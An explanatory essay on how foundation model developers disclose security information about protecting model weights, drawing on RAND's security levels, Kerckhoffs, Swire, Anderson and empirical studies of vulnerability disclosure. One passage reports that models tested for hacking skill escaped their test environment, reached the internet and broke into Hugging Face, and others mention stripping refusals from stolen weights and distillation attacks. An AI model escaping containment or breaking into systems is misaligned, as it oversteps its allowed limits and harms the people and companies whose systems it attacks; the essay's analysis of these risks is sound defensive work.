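# What foundation model developers disclose about their security, and whether disclosure makes models safer from attack

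## What there is to disclose, and who would read it

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that people then adapt to many uses. Claude, GPT and Gemini all run on such models. Training produces the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that store what the model has learned. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without its developer. A security-relevant disclosure is any information a developer releases, to the public or to a chosen recipient, that could make its models easier or harder to steal, tamper with or misuse.

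Theft matters because weights are very expensive to make and cost little to use. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) puts the investment behind today's strongest models in the billions. Running a stolen copy takes computing power, which RAND put at under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). It also takes the architecture, the plan of how the model's parts connect, which a thief may be able to work out from the weights.

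The thief also escapes supervision. A developer that serves its model over the internet from its own machines can screen requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. It can't do any of this for a copy on someone else's machines, and it can't get the copy back. Whoever holds the copy can also train it further, for instance to remove the refusals the developer trained in. RAND knew of at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly: a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

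### Four kinds of information

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it wrote that it protected its model weights with more than 100 security controls, and named a few. Two people must authorise access to the weights, staff machines run only approved software, and a cap limits how fast data can leave the systems that store the weights. The cap helps because the weights are large. Copying out a terabyte takes under three hours at 100 megabytes a second, but more than eleven days at one megabyte a second, which gives staff more time to notice. Anthropic's announcement did not say what rate the cap allows.

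Known weaknesses can be very general or very specific. In an August 2026 risk report, Anthropic conceded that its security would not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), but that admission does not identify a particular gap. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a specific flaw that the security company Xint found in OpenAI's compaction, the step that condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue it. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces, a model's working notes, from one model to another, which could make it cheaper to build a rival.

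Past incidents include break-ins, leaks and escapes from test environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models being tested for hacking skill had escaped their closed environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion the week before without saying who was responsible, Conger recounted in *Autonomous Threat*. Incident reports also tend to reveal weaknesses, and this one showed that OpenAI's test environment had a flaw that a capable model could use to escape.

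Technical material about a model covers its weights, training data, code and architecture. IBM, for example, describes its training data in enough detail for outside researchers to replicate it and lets outside parties such as auditors see the data, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

The technical material also includes know-how. RAND researchers Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a thief can use stolen weights at once, but needs computing power, data and engineers to use a stolen training method. A thief who has those can apply the method to every later model. Know-how is also much harder to keep secret than weights. Participants in the researchers' workshop remarked that the attention mechanism, which is central to nearly all current language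 models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

### Who reads it

Anything on a public page reaches all its readers at once, and they want very different things from it.

A customer, such as a hospital considering sending patient records through a model, wants to know about the developer's controls and incidents before deciding whether to buy and what to send. Regulators and lawmakers compare a developer's precautions with the danger of its models, and may write rules where the precautions fall short. After the Hugging Face break-in, Greg Casar, a member of the US Congress, called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Researchers look for flaws the developer missed, as Xint did, or design better defences. Investors want to know what the company could lose and how much protecting it will cost. That cost can be considerable. Anthropic delayed training its next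 model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of employees to security work, according to a spokesperson in ynet's *חשש בארה"ב*, an Israeli news report of December 2026.

Competitors may use disclosures to borrow a good defence, which harms nobody, or to help them copy the model. One way to copy a model is distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model. Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If a developer described how it detects bulk querying, a firm like that could use the description to avoid detection.

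Criminals look for the easiest way in, so any hint of outdated software or exposed passwords saves them work. Insiders already know much that the company doesn't publish, but they may not know how closely it watches them. Telling them can improve security. RAND's lists of measures include making employees aware that the company monitors interactions with the weights, presumably because people who expect to be caught are less likely to try.

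State intelligence services are the hardest readers to reason about. They can combine published facts with intercepted messages and accounts from recruited staff. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so outsiders can only guess how much a disclosure adds to what such a service already knows.

These groups overlap. A job applicant can be a spy, and an investor can act for a government, which is why RAND's list of defences against state attackers includes vetting investors.

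### RAND's attack vectors and security levels

Much of the vocabulary for judging how well a developer guards its weights comes from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff from frontier AI companies and government specialists, and drew up a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring a thief closer to the weights. They sorted the vectors into nine categories:

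- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the access control system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as distillation
- difficult forms of access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- unauthorised physical access, up to and including military takeover
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, such as bribery and extortion

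The experts then scored, from 1 to 5, how feasible each vector was for each of five classes of attacker, in most cases assuming a target with only basic security. RAND used the scores to build its scale, on which a defence against a vector first appears at the lowest level where the vector scored above 1 for that level's attacker. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so the defences against those eight appear only near the top of the scale.

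| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and far more access |
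| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND hedged these definitions, saying that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attacker, or most of that attacker's attempts, and that an SL5 system is one for which somebody could plausibly make that claim. SL2 requires good ordinary practice applied everywhere, and its threat model excludes insiders. SL3 requires reducing the attack surface (the points where an attacker could get in or take something out) and the number of people with access to the weights. SL4 requires hardware to enforce the limits on outgoing data. SL5 puts the weights, except those in production use, on a network with no outside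 connection and adds eight independent layers of security. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

A developer's claim to have reached a level deserves some caution. RAND said its lists were benchmarks, not a compliance regime. Its experts agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. Strength in one category also does not make up for a gap in another, because a thief needs only one route. Readers can therefore infer little about Anthropic's level from its hundred-odd controls until they know which of the nine categories those controls cover.

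RAND's lists also include measures that affect disclosure. SL2 includes bug bounties, which are payments to outsiders who report flaws. SL4 includes designating certain details of the weight security system as sensitive. A developer that followed the whole scale would therefore invite outsiders to look for flaws while withholding some details of how it protects its weights.

In December 2026, Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic stood at or just below SL3 on the scale, according to two people familiar with the matter. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that neither was fully at SL3. ynet noted that the report contained no evidence of theft by Chinese hackers.

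Two documents from 2026 build on the 2024 study without replacing its five levels. In July, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues renamed them weight security levels, WSL1 to WSL5, and added five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for know-how. The attacker classes stayed the same. The list for know-how has 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six of the vectors are new, including shoulder surfing and drawing secrets out of people in conversation. A developer might reasonably aim for both WSL4 and ISL2, so "level 4" alone is now ambiguous.

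The other document, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, covers only the top of the scale. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published this first draft, version 0.1, in March for a non-profit task force that includes engineers from the leading laboratories. They wrote it as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls, so it lists only what SL5 adds. They concentrated on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, because they want laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. RAND's 2024 study covered only the theft of weights, while the draft also covers sabotage and protects research, inputs and outputs. The draft publicly describes how to stop the world's best intelligence services and lists problems that are still unsolved, so Thiergart and colleagues evidently thought the general design safe to publish. That does not show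 whether it would be safe for a company to publish the details of its own installation.

### Transparency and openness

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly scoring of what developers make public, distinguishes openness from transparency, though people often use the terms interchangeably. As Stanford HAI defines them, a model is open if anyone can get its weights, and a company is transparent if it tells the public a good deal about how it works. A company can be transparent without releasing its models' weights, or it can release weights and disclose little else, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have done.

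The difference between openness and transparency matters a lot for security. RAND observed that once weights are public, guarding particular copies of them has no value, so releasing them removes the need to prevent their theft. A transparent developer can keep its weights private while telling outsiders something about how it protects them. A developer of an open-weight model can still have security incidents and weaknesses to disclose.

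*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers all four kinds of information, though unevenly. One of its 100 questions concerns measures against model theft, and another concerns whether the developer discloses major security incidents. Many cover data, code and architecture. The questions about weaknesses mainly concern how reports of flaws reach the developer. They cover whether the developer pays for such reports, whether it has a process for receiving them, and its policy on legal action against people who test its models in good faith. No question calls for a list of the security holes a developer knows about.

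### The dispute

RAND accepted that developers hold security information they cannot responsibly share with outsiders, since a description of the defences would also help an attacker get past them. In the same passage it warned that if only insiders ever see the plans, one security team's peculiar view of the risks can have consequences far beyond the company. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that firms underinvest in top-level security because they bear the cost while the benefit spreads across society. If so, outsiders have to press for more, and to do that they need to know how firms protect their models. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said after the July break-in, "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret." Supporters and opponents of disclosure disagree most about how much a published fact helps an attacker who may have known it already.

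## Judging whether a published fact helps an attacker

Cryptographers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a published fact helps an attacker. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed six principles for military ciphers, the second of which was that a cipher must stay secure even if the enemy steals its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". In the modern version, given in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of its key (the secret value that locks and unlocks the messages), and its designers should treat everything else as public knowledge.

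Both men told designers what to assume, not what to publish. An army that follows Kerckhoffs may still lock its cipher machines in a safe, as long as its messages would stay secret if someone broke into the safe.

*Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, explains why cryptographers would rather rely on a secret key than a secret method. Keys can differ from place to place and from day to day, so losing one does limited damage. A designer can also calculate how long an enemy would need to guess a random key, but not a method. A navy moving troops can't encrypt a ship, so it has to keep the route secret. An AI developer is sometimes in the same position, because it can encrypt stored weights but not its guards' rounds or its staff's habits.

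Secrecy about a design gives some protection because it adds to an attacker's work, as one of the people who popularised the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the 1990s later wrote for CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University. Secrecy becomes a problem when the owners of a system learn of a flaw and try to stay safe by keeping it quiet indefinitely.

Two hypothetical controls on outgoing data illustrate how to apply Kerckhoffs's principle to the theft of weights. If hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte a second, a thief who knows the limit still needs more than eleven days to copy a terabyte. If software instead raises an alarm whenever 50 gigabytes leave in one day, a thief who knows the threshold can take 49 gigabytes a day and have the terabyte in three weeks without setting off the alarm. The developer could therefore publish the hardware limit with little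 risk, but publishing the alarm's threshold would make the alarm ineffective.

Petitcolas also draws from Kerckhoffs the general lesson that a system should have few secrets, and that its owner should be able to replace them easily. A developer can change a password in minutes, but may need months to rearrange a network and years to replace a building. So it would be unwise to rely on a secret floor plan to protect the weights, or to publish the plan casually, since the developer could not quickly change the building.

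### Swire's conditions

Peter Swire, a law professor and former chief counsellor for privacy in the Clinton administration, asked how far Kerckhoffs's assumption holds outside cryptography. In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, Swire (2004) concluded that computer scientists' slogan against obscurity and the military's "loose lips sink ships" are both often wrong. His model, which Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises, sorts disclosures by how much they help attackers and how much they help defenders. The four cases below use Swire's names, and the examples apply them to model weights.

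| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the fact that a developer encrypts its stored weights | Open source: a new encryption method that outsiders can test |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the threshold of an alarm on outgoing data | Information sharing: signs of a new attack that is hitting several developers |

To decide whether a fact should be hidden or open, Swire looked at how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each try, how much they tell each other, and whether openness helps defenders improve. His standard example, from *What Should be Hidden and Open in Computer Security* (2001), is a pit covered with leaves. The pit works well against the first trespasser but badly against anyone who has watched somebody fall in or heard about it from a friend.

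Attackers on the internet can usually try again and again with almost no effort or risk. Swire reported in 2001 that US military computers came under attack more than 10,000 times a month. How easily someone can keep trying to steal a model's weights depends on the method. A thief can send thousands of strange requests to the model's public interface, or thousands of deceptive emails to staff. Bribing an engineer or breaking into a data centre is harder to repeat, because a failed attempt may end in an arrest and will put the developer on guard. Keeping details of the login page secret therefore achieves little, but keeping guard rotas secret may achieve a good deal.

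Dave Aitel of the security company Immunity thought Swire had confused two kinds of attack. In *Security & Obscurity*, Aitel (2004) pointed out that a researcher who owns a copy of a program can study it for as long as he likes and restart it whenever something goes wrong. Someone breaking into another person's running machine can't do this. Aitel meant this as a reason to discard Swire's model, but the distinction makes the model more useful for AI developers. They build their systems largely from commercial products, such as operating systems, chips and network equipment. An attacker can buy the same products and practise on them unobserved, but he can't buy the developer's setup for connecting and monitoring them. If a developer names the product and version that guards its weights, attackers can make most of their mistakes on their own copies, where the developer won't see them.

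How much an attacker learns from a failed attempt depends on the defence. He can tell when a request has been blocked, but he learns nothing from a hidden camera. For this reason, Swire thought defenders should usually keep the details of surveillance secret, even where openness is best for everything else. Defenders can reveal such details by accident. If they publish a photograph of a burglar, other burglars can work out from its angle where the camera is. Similarly, a developer that names the log in which it spotted an intruder shows the next intruder which log to avoid.

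In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack (2004) wrote that the amount attackers learn is harder to estimate than Swire had suggested, and warned that defenders who underestimate it will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that it was often hard to estimate.

Swire observed that hackers can post a working method worldwide within hours. But his interviews with security experts suggested that knowledge often spreads surprisingly slowly, and that many attackers only follow someone else's instructions and get stuck if a step fails. Publication can give these attackers knowledge they lack.

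*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that attacks on software flaws started sooner and spread further after full disclosure. State services are unlikely to publish their methods, but their teams can share what they learn with each other for years. Publishing a fact therefore probably helps the strongest attackers least, since they may already know it, and helps competent criminals without good contacts most. This is uncertain because, as Shostack noted, outsiders can't easily tell how well the underground market in such information works.

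Publication helps defenders most when there are many of them, when nobody can inform them without also informing attackers, and when nobody can order them to act. Swire's example was Microsoft Outlook. Millions of people had to install a fix, so Microsoft could hardly tell all of them about a flaw and keep it from hackers. A developer's own data centre is the opposite case, since the developer can repair it without telling anyone. The handful of companies that guard the most valuable weights can also warn each other privately.

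That leaves accountability as the main reason to publish. Swire expected government agencies and companies with market power to hide more than is good for society. So when a developer judges a fact too dangerous to publish, somebody who doesn't share its interests should review that judgment.

### Anderson's equivalence result

Swire rated his effects only as high or low. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson used mathematics to compare how much openness helps attackers and defenders. He concluded that, under idealised assumptions, it helps both equally.

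In a large program with many bugs, let ε be the chance that one random test triggers a particular bug. Testers fix each bug they find, so the chance that the bug remains after t tests is about e^(−εt), which shrinks towards zero as testing continues. An attacker's next attempt amounts to one more test, so its chance of success is the sum, over all the bugs, of the chance of hitting the bug (ε) times the chance that it is still there (e^(−εt)).

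The sum depends on how many bugs there are of each kind. Anderson, in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, argues that in a large, well-tested program the number of bugs with chance ε is roughly proportional to k/ε, where k reflects the quality of the original code. Rare bugs thus far outnumber common ones. The sum is then

∫ ε × (k/ε) × e^(−εt) dε ≈ k/t

so twice as much testing halves the attacker's chance.

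Now close the system, so that every bug becomes λ times harder to trigger. Attackers do worse, but the testers did worse too, and left more bugs behind for the attackers to find:

∫ (ε/λ) × (k/ε) × e^(−εt/λ) dε ≈ k/t

The two λs cancel. In Anderson's illustration, when bugs become five times harder to find, one that took ten minutes to find takes nearly an hour, but a product still needs 10,000 hours of testing to run 10,000 hours between failures.

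The cancellation requires testers and attackers to know equally much. The same arithmetic covers the cases where they don't:

| Testers know the design | Attackers know the design | Chance that an attempt succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | k/t |
| No | No | k/t |
| Yes | No | k/(λt) |
| No | Yes | λk/t |

An AI developer's private infrastructure usually belongs in the third row, because staff test it with full knowledge while most thieves start without any. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. If λ is 4, secrecy cuts a thief's chance from k/t to k/(4t). Publication would give up that advantage in exchange for testing by outsiders. If outsiders add u tests to the staff's t, the chance becomes k/(t + u), which is lower than k/(4t) only if outsiders run more than three times as many tests as the staff.

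A popular product can easily attract that much testing. Anderson contrasts dozens of in-house testers with tens of thousands of volunteers. But an outsider who tested a developer's private network without permission would be breaking in. If the developer invites testers, it can show them the design privately instead of publishing it.

The fourth row shows a risk for developers that keep their designs secret. If a developer tests its defences only with hired teams who know nothing about the design, and the design then leaks, a thief's chance of success is four times the estimate from those tests.

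These calculations rely on Anderson's assumptions that there are enough bugs for statistics to apply, that the bugs are independent, that people find them at random, and that the owner fixes them at once. All four are doubtful for a developer's infrastructure. The infrastructure is a single installation, where one badly placed password may matter more than everything else, and some of its weaknesses are people a thief could bribe. Attackers also don't search at random. Experienced testers look first at recently added code, where most bugs are, so a developer that announces a move to new systems tells attackers where to look.

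Bugs can also be related, so publishing one can help people find others. For about twenty years, banks protected cash machine PINs with special processors that few people outside the payment industry studied, so the lack of known attacks did not show that the processors were secure. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.

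The assumption that vendors fix flaws promptly fails most often. A study that Anderson cites found that IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe operating systems, on average, the eighth time customers reported them. He also describes vendors that kept quiet about flaws until television coverage forced them to act, and one that spent a nine-month grace period arguing about which department was to blame. Testing improves security only if someone acts on the results, so for a developer that delays repairs, the threat of publicity may improve security more than secrecy would.

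Even prompt repair hardly helps when a system has a great many flaws that are each hard to find. Anderson imagines a system with a million bugs, each of which would take a billion hours to find on average. An attacker would find one of them in about 1,000 hours, but a defender who searched for a million hours would have only about one chance in a thousand of having found that same bug. The developer of such a system would do better to remove whole classes of flaw, or to make sure that a single flaw doesn't give an attacker access to the weights.

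### What AI can borrow from computer security

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) ask what the AI community can learn from these older arguments. They accept that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it creates a false sense of security and because they think decades of experience show that closed practices gradually weaken designs.

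Security engineers use modelling because nobody can write down everything that "secure" means for a complex system. They state which attackers the system should withstand, under what conditions, and which threats are out of scope. Hall and colleagues find that AI research is weaker at stating what is out of scope. Anthropic's admission about insiders and state-backed hackers is such a statement, and customers can use it.

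Disclosure can also help defenders, because outsiders find flaws that insiders miss, provided that they have access and companies don't punish them for looking. The terms of service of many prominent AI tools forbid or discourage this work. Hall and colleagues also cite the security writer Bruce Schneier's warning that open code is safer only if people actually study it and its developers fix bugs promptly.

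The remaining theme is public trust. Most people can't judge encryption or AI and often can't avoid using them, so they depend on certificates, regulation and professional norms.

The many-eyes theme is the hardest to apply to the protection of weights, because outsiders can't examine a private installation. *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (Swire, 2004) answers a critique in which Barry Fitzgerald made a related point. He argued that free-software advocates demand disclosure of programs that people have received, but not of programs that are never distributed. Hall and colleagues write mainly about transparency, not about how to secure AI, and they don't ask anyone to reveal every detail.

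They describe a compromise that suits AI developers. NIST, the US standards agency, holds public competitions in which anyone can attack a proposed encryption method. Companies then use the winning methods inside systems whose wider design they keep secret. A developer could likewise publish a general method for guarding model weights and withhold the details of its own installation.

*The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* argues that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, but that in other fields the effect depends on whether an adequate defence exists and whether attackers would have found the information anyway. A flaw in a model, for example, may be much harder to fix than a bug in a program.

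### Deterrence and signalling

Publication can also change how many people attack. Swire compared the hidden pit with a high wall, which attackers can see from a distance and may decide not to climb. The pit can't deter attackers until they know about it.

Deterrence works best on attackers who have other options. A criminal gang that reads about a developer's strong controls may attack a competitor with weaker ones instead. A state that wants one particular model has less reason to give up, and may use the same description to plan its attack. Unlikely attackers can be determined too. Anderson recalls that when Sky-TV encrypted the channel that showed *Star Trek* in the early 1990s, German students who could no longer watch it legally worked hard to break the system.

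A developer's silence about its security can also influence attackers. If developers with strong security gain customers by describing it, most of them will do so, and readers will start to suspect that developers who say nothing have weak security. Attackers can draw the same conclusion and try the silent companies first. They may be wrong, because a developer with strong security may have good reasons for silence.

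A published claim is a useful signal only if a developer with weak security would find it hard to make. Any company can write that it takes security seriously. It is riskier to promise, before an outside audit begins, to publish the auditor's report. Hall and colleagues describe this practice in the software industry. However, Anderson found that some vendors that had claimed absolute protection were reluctant to issue fixes because doing so might undermine that claim.

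A developer can often deter attackers without revealing the details of its defenses. For example, it can announce that it monitors all access to the weights but not disclose what triggers an alarm.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer faces 20 serious attempts a year to steal its weights, and each has a 2% chance of success. It should expect 20 × 0.02 = 0.40 thefts a year, or two every five years. Publishing a description of its controls would save attackers some work and raise the chance that each attempt succeeds to 2.2%. If the number of attempts stayed the same, expected thefts would rise to 0.44 a year.

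Publishing the description therefore reduces expected thefts only if it deters at least two of the twenty attempts. The break-even point is 0.40 ÷ 0.022, or about 18.2 attempts. Nineteen attempts would give 0.418 expected thefts, more than the 0.40 expected without publication, and eighteen would give 0.396.

How many attempts the developer has to deter depends on who makes them. Suppose 16 attempts come from amateurs, each with a 0.5% chance of success, and four come from states, each with an 8% chance. The expected number of successes is again 0.40. If publication raises everyone's chance by a tenth, the developer has to deter eight amateur attempts, or just one state attempt, to bring the expected number below 0.40. If the states already knew everything in the description, only the amateurs' chance would rise, and deterring two amateur attempts would be enough.

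The answer also changes if readers of the description spot mistakes and the developer corrects them. In the simple case, if the corrections cut the 2.2% chance by a twentieth, to 2.09%, deterring one attempt is enough to make publication worthwhile. If they cut it by more than about 9%, the chance falls below the original 2%, and publication is worthwhile even if it deters nobody.

Breaking even is harder if the fixes are delayed. If they take six months, the first ten attempts produce 0.22 expected thefts, and each later attempt's chance of success must fall to 1.8% for the developer to break even over the year. A developer can't take back stolen weights, so it has a strong reason to make the fixes before it publishes.

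The assessment should also compare publication with private review, not only with silence. Suppose outside experts would find the same mistakes in confidence, and correcting them cuts the thief's chance of success by a tenth, from 2% to 1.8%. Private review then gives 0.36 expected thefts, while publication gives a chance of 1.98% and 0.396 expected thefts. In this example, publication is slightly better than silence. It is worse than private review unless it also deters attackers or the developer would ignore private advice.

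No developer could learn these percentages from its own history, because telling a 2% chance from a 2.2% chance with reasonable confidence would take about 80,000 attempts under each condition. The calculation still shows how much deterrence or repair a supporter of publication must assume.

### A test for a single fact

A developer, or someone judging its decision, can put these questions to any one fact:

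1. Which attacker would act differently after reading it, and how? If there is no plausible answer, publish it.
2. Could that attacker learn it cheaply anyway, for instance from a failed login, a job advertisement or a supplier's manual? If so, secrecy is worth little.
3. Would the control still work against someone who knew the fact? If not, withhold the fact and strengthen the control.
4. How long would the developer need to change what the fact describes? The longer it would take, the stronger the case for publishing should be.
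5. Who would use the fact to improve security or to demand improvement? If a private copy would serve that reader equally well, send one.
6. Does the fact reveal more when an attacker combines it with what is already public? If so, put the same questions to the combination.

A developer can publish the fact that two people must authorise access to its weights. A thief who reads this learns that he must deceive or bribe two people, but the rule still makes theft harder, and customers and regulators can use the information. Publishing the names of those two people would give a foreign intelligence service a list of targets, and no customer needs the names. The name and version of the software that records the approvals would let a thief buy a copy and practise attacking it, but an auditor may need these details to check for known flaws, so the developer should disclose them to the auditor but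 not to the public.

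## What past disclosure did to attacks and defences

No published study measures how an AI developer's security changed after the developer disclosed something about it. The closest evidence comes from older subjects with enough events to count: flaws in ordinary software, thefts of customer data, and security-risk passages in companies' annual reports. Almost all of this evidence is observational, and some of the numbers are less reliable than they look.

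### Attacks on published software flaws

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used records from 14 honeypots. These are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any traffic to them is suspicious. The records cover nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 software flaws at random and counted the attacks on each. At any given time, each flaw was secret, public but without a patch (an update that fixes it), or patched.

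The paper's simplest estimate compares the change in attacks on published flaws from one period to the next with the change in attacks on secret flaws. It puts the effect of publication at 0.74 extra attacks per computer per day. Much of that seems to come from a sign error. Average attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the paper's table records this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, the average effect of publication drops to about 0.25, and the paper's estimate that patching a known flaw prevents 0.48 attacks a day drops to roughly zero. Three of the eight comparisons behind the publication estimate have standard errors of about two attacks a day, so 0.25 is indistinguishable from zero.

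A second estimate, which compares each flaw with itself over time, gives 0.11 extra attacks a day after publication. A third, which allows the attack rate to vary with the flaw's age, shows a burst after publication that fades over the following months. It also predicts dozens of attacks a day on a newly published flaw, but the honeypots recorded fewer than one a day on average, so only the direction of the effect it finds deserves much trust.

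Patches helped attackers too, presumably because a patch shows what the vendor changed. The first attack came 40 days on average after a flaw became public without a patch, compared with 16 days when a patch came out at the same time.

Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, which leaves little data for such fine distinctions. Arora and colleagues also warned that honeypots can't show targeted attacks on an organisation or attacks by its own employees. A decoy holds nothing worth stealing, so it mostly records people who attack whatever they find.

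A much larger dataset supports the idea of an early burst. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham, compares flaws that finders announced to everyone at once (full disclosure) with those they first reported privately to software or security vendors (limited disclosure). The researchers wrote on an LSE blog that they used 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a Temple University course summary.

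Attacks on fully disclosed flaws started sooner and reached more firms, but they ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same. Mitra and Ransbotham think attackers gave up earlier because defenders put countermeasures in place earlier. Full disclosure made a bigger difference when many other flaws came out at the same time, which suggests that attackers take advantage of overworked security staff.

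The main weakness is that finders chose how to disclose. A finder who sees criminals already using a flaw has good reason to warn everyone immediately, and attacks on that flaw would start early whatever the finder did. A detection system also raises an alert for any attack attempt it recognises, whether or not the attempt succeeds.

Private reporting looks somewhat better in *Acquisition and Diffusion of Technology Innovation* (Ransbotham, 2008). One chapter of this doctoral thesis studies programmes that pay people for reporting flaws, which critics had worried would leak. Over two years of alerts, attackers were as likely to eventually exploit flaws from these programmes as other flaws, but less likely to do so in the first week, and the overall volume of alerts was lower.

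### Publicity and the speed of repair

Supporters of publication argue that vendors fix flaws faster when the flaws are public. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested this with records from CERT, a US centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, and from the SecurityFocus database. On any given day, a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly two and a half times as likely to release one if the flaw was public. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws, and open-source vendors were faster than others.

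The effect of publicity is hard to separate from that of severity. A 2016 post on the software blog The Shape of Code, *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?*, re-analysed the team's data for 2001 to 2003 and found that public flaws stayed open longer overall than private ones. The blogger's explanation was that finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first.

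After adjusting for severity, the blogger concluded that patches take 35% longer when only the vendor knows about the flaw, or 63% longer in a revised model. But the blogger appears to have misread the first model, in which a positive coefficient means a quicker patch. On the usual reading, the post's figures imply that vendors fixed a privately reported flaw of average severity faster than a public one in 2001 and 2002, but slower in 2003. The post therefore doesn't confirm the 2010 result, and the large swings from year to year in its estimates are a reason to be wary of any single figure.

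A patch also protects a firm only once the firm installs it. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein (2023), in *Upgraded software and embedded improvements*, tracked the software that ran the websites of more than 150,000 medium and large US firms and organisations from 2000 to 2018. They used the Internet Archive's records to see which version of Apache, a free program that serves web pages, each site was running. Nearly 76% of the firms they analysed went at least six months without installing updates that fixed severe flaws. Firms did not update faster in response to news of a severe flaw.

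One such delay let hackers steal the private information of more than 143 million people from the credit agency Equifax in 2017, through a flaw for which a patch had existed for two months. Murciano-Goroff and colleagues suggest that, because so many firms are inattentive, vendors may serve society better by revealing less about the flaws their updates fix. They also found that firms using cloud hosting updated sooner, so having one specialist maintain the software for many customers removes part of the problem.

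### Breach notification laws

Between 2003 and 2018 every US state passed a law requiring companies to tell people when a breach exposes their personal data. The laws were meant to help people protect themselves, for instance by freezing their credit files, and to encourage companies to invest in security to avoid the cost and embarrassment of sending notices.

Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, made the first estimate of the laws' effect. They used identity theft complaints to the US Federal Trade Commission for each of the 50 states in every half-year from 2002 to 2009. States adopted their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in complaints in a state that had just adopted one with the change in states that had not. They adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.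 The preprint reports that the laws reduced identity theft by 5.7% on average. The Kansas City Fed's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2016) gives the later figure of 6.1%, which people usually quote.

The result depended on the years included. According to Romanosky's account, the first version of the study found no effect, and the team found a fall of about 6% only after adding data up to 2009. *Recommended* (Dissent, 2010), a post on a website about data breaches, reproduces that account.

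The size of the fall is also a little surprising. Romanosky and colleagues describe it as a fall in identity theft caused by breaches, but their data cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets and stolen post. Two studies they cite traced about 27% and 35% of cases to businesses. If the 6.1% is a share of all complaints, the laws must have prevented roughly a fifth of the thefts they could affect, which seems a large effect for a notification letter.

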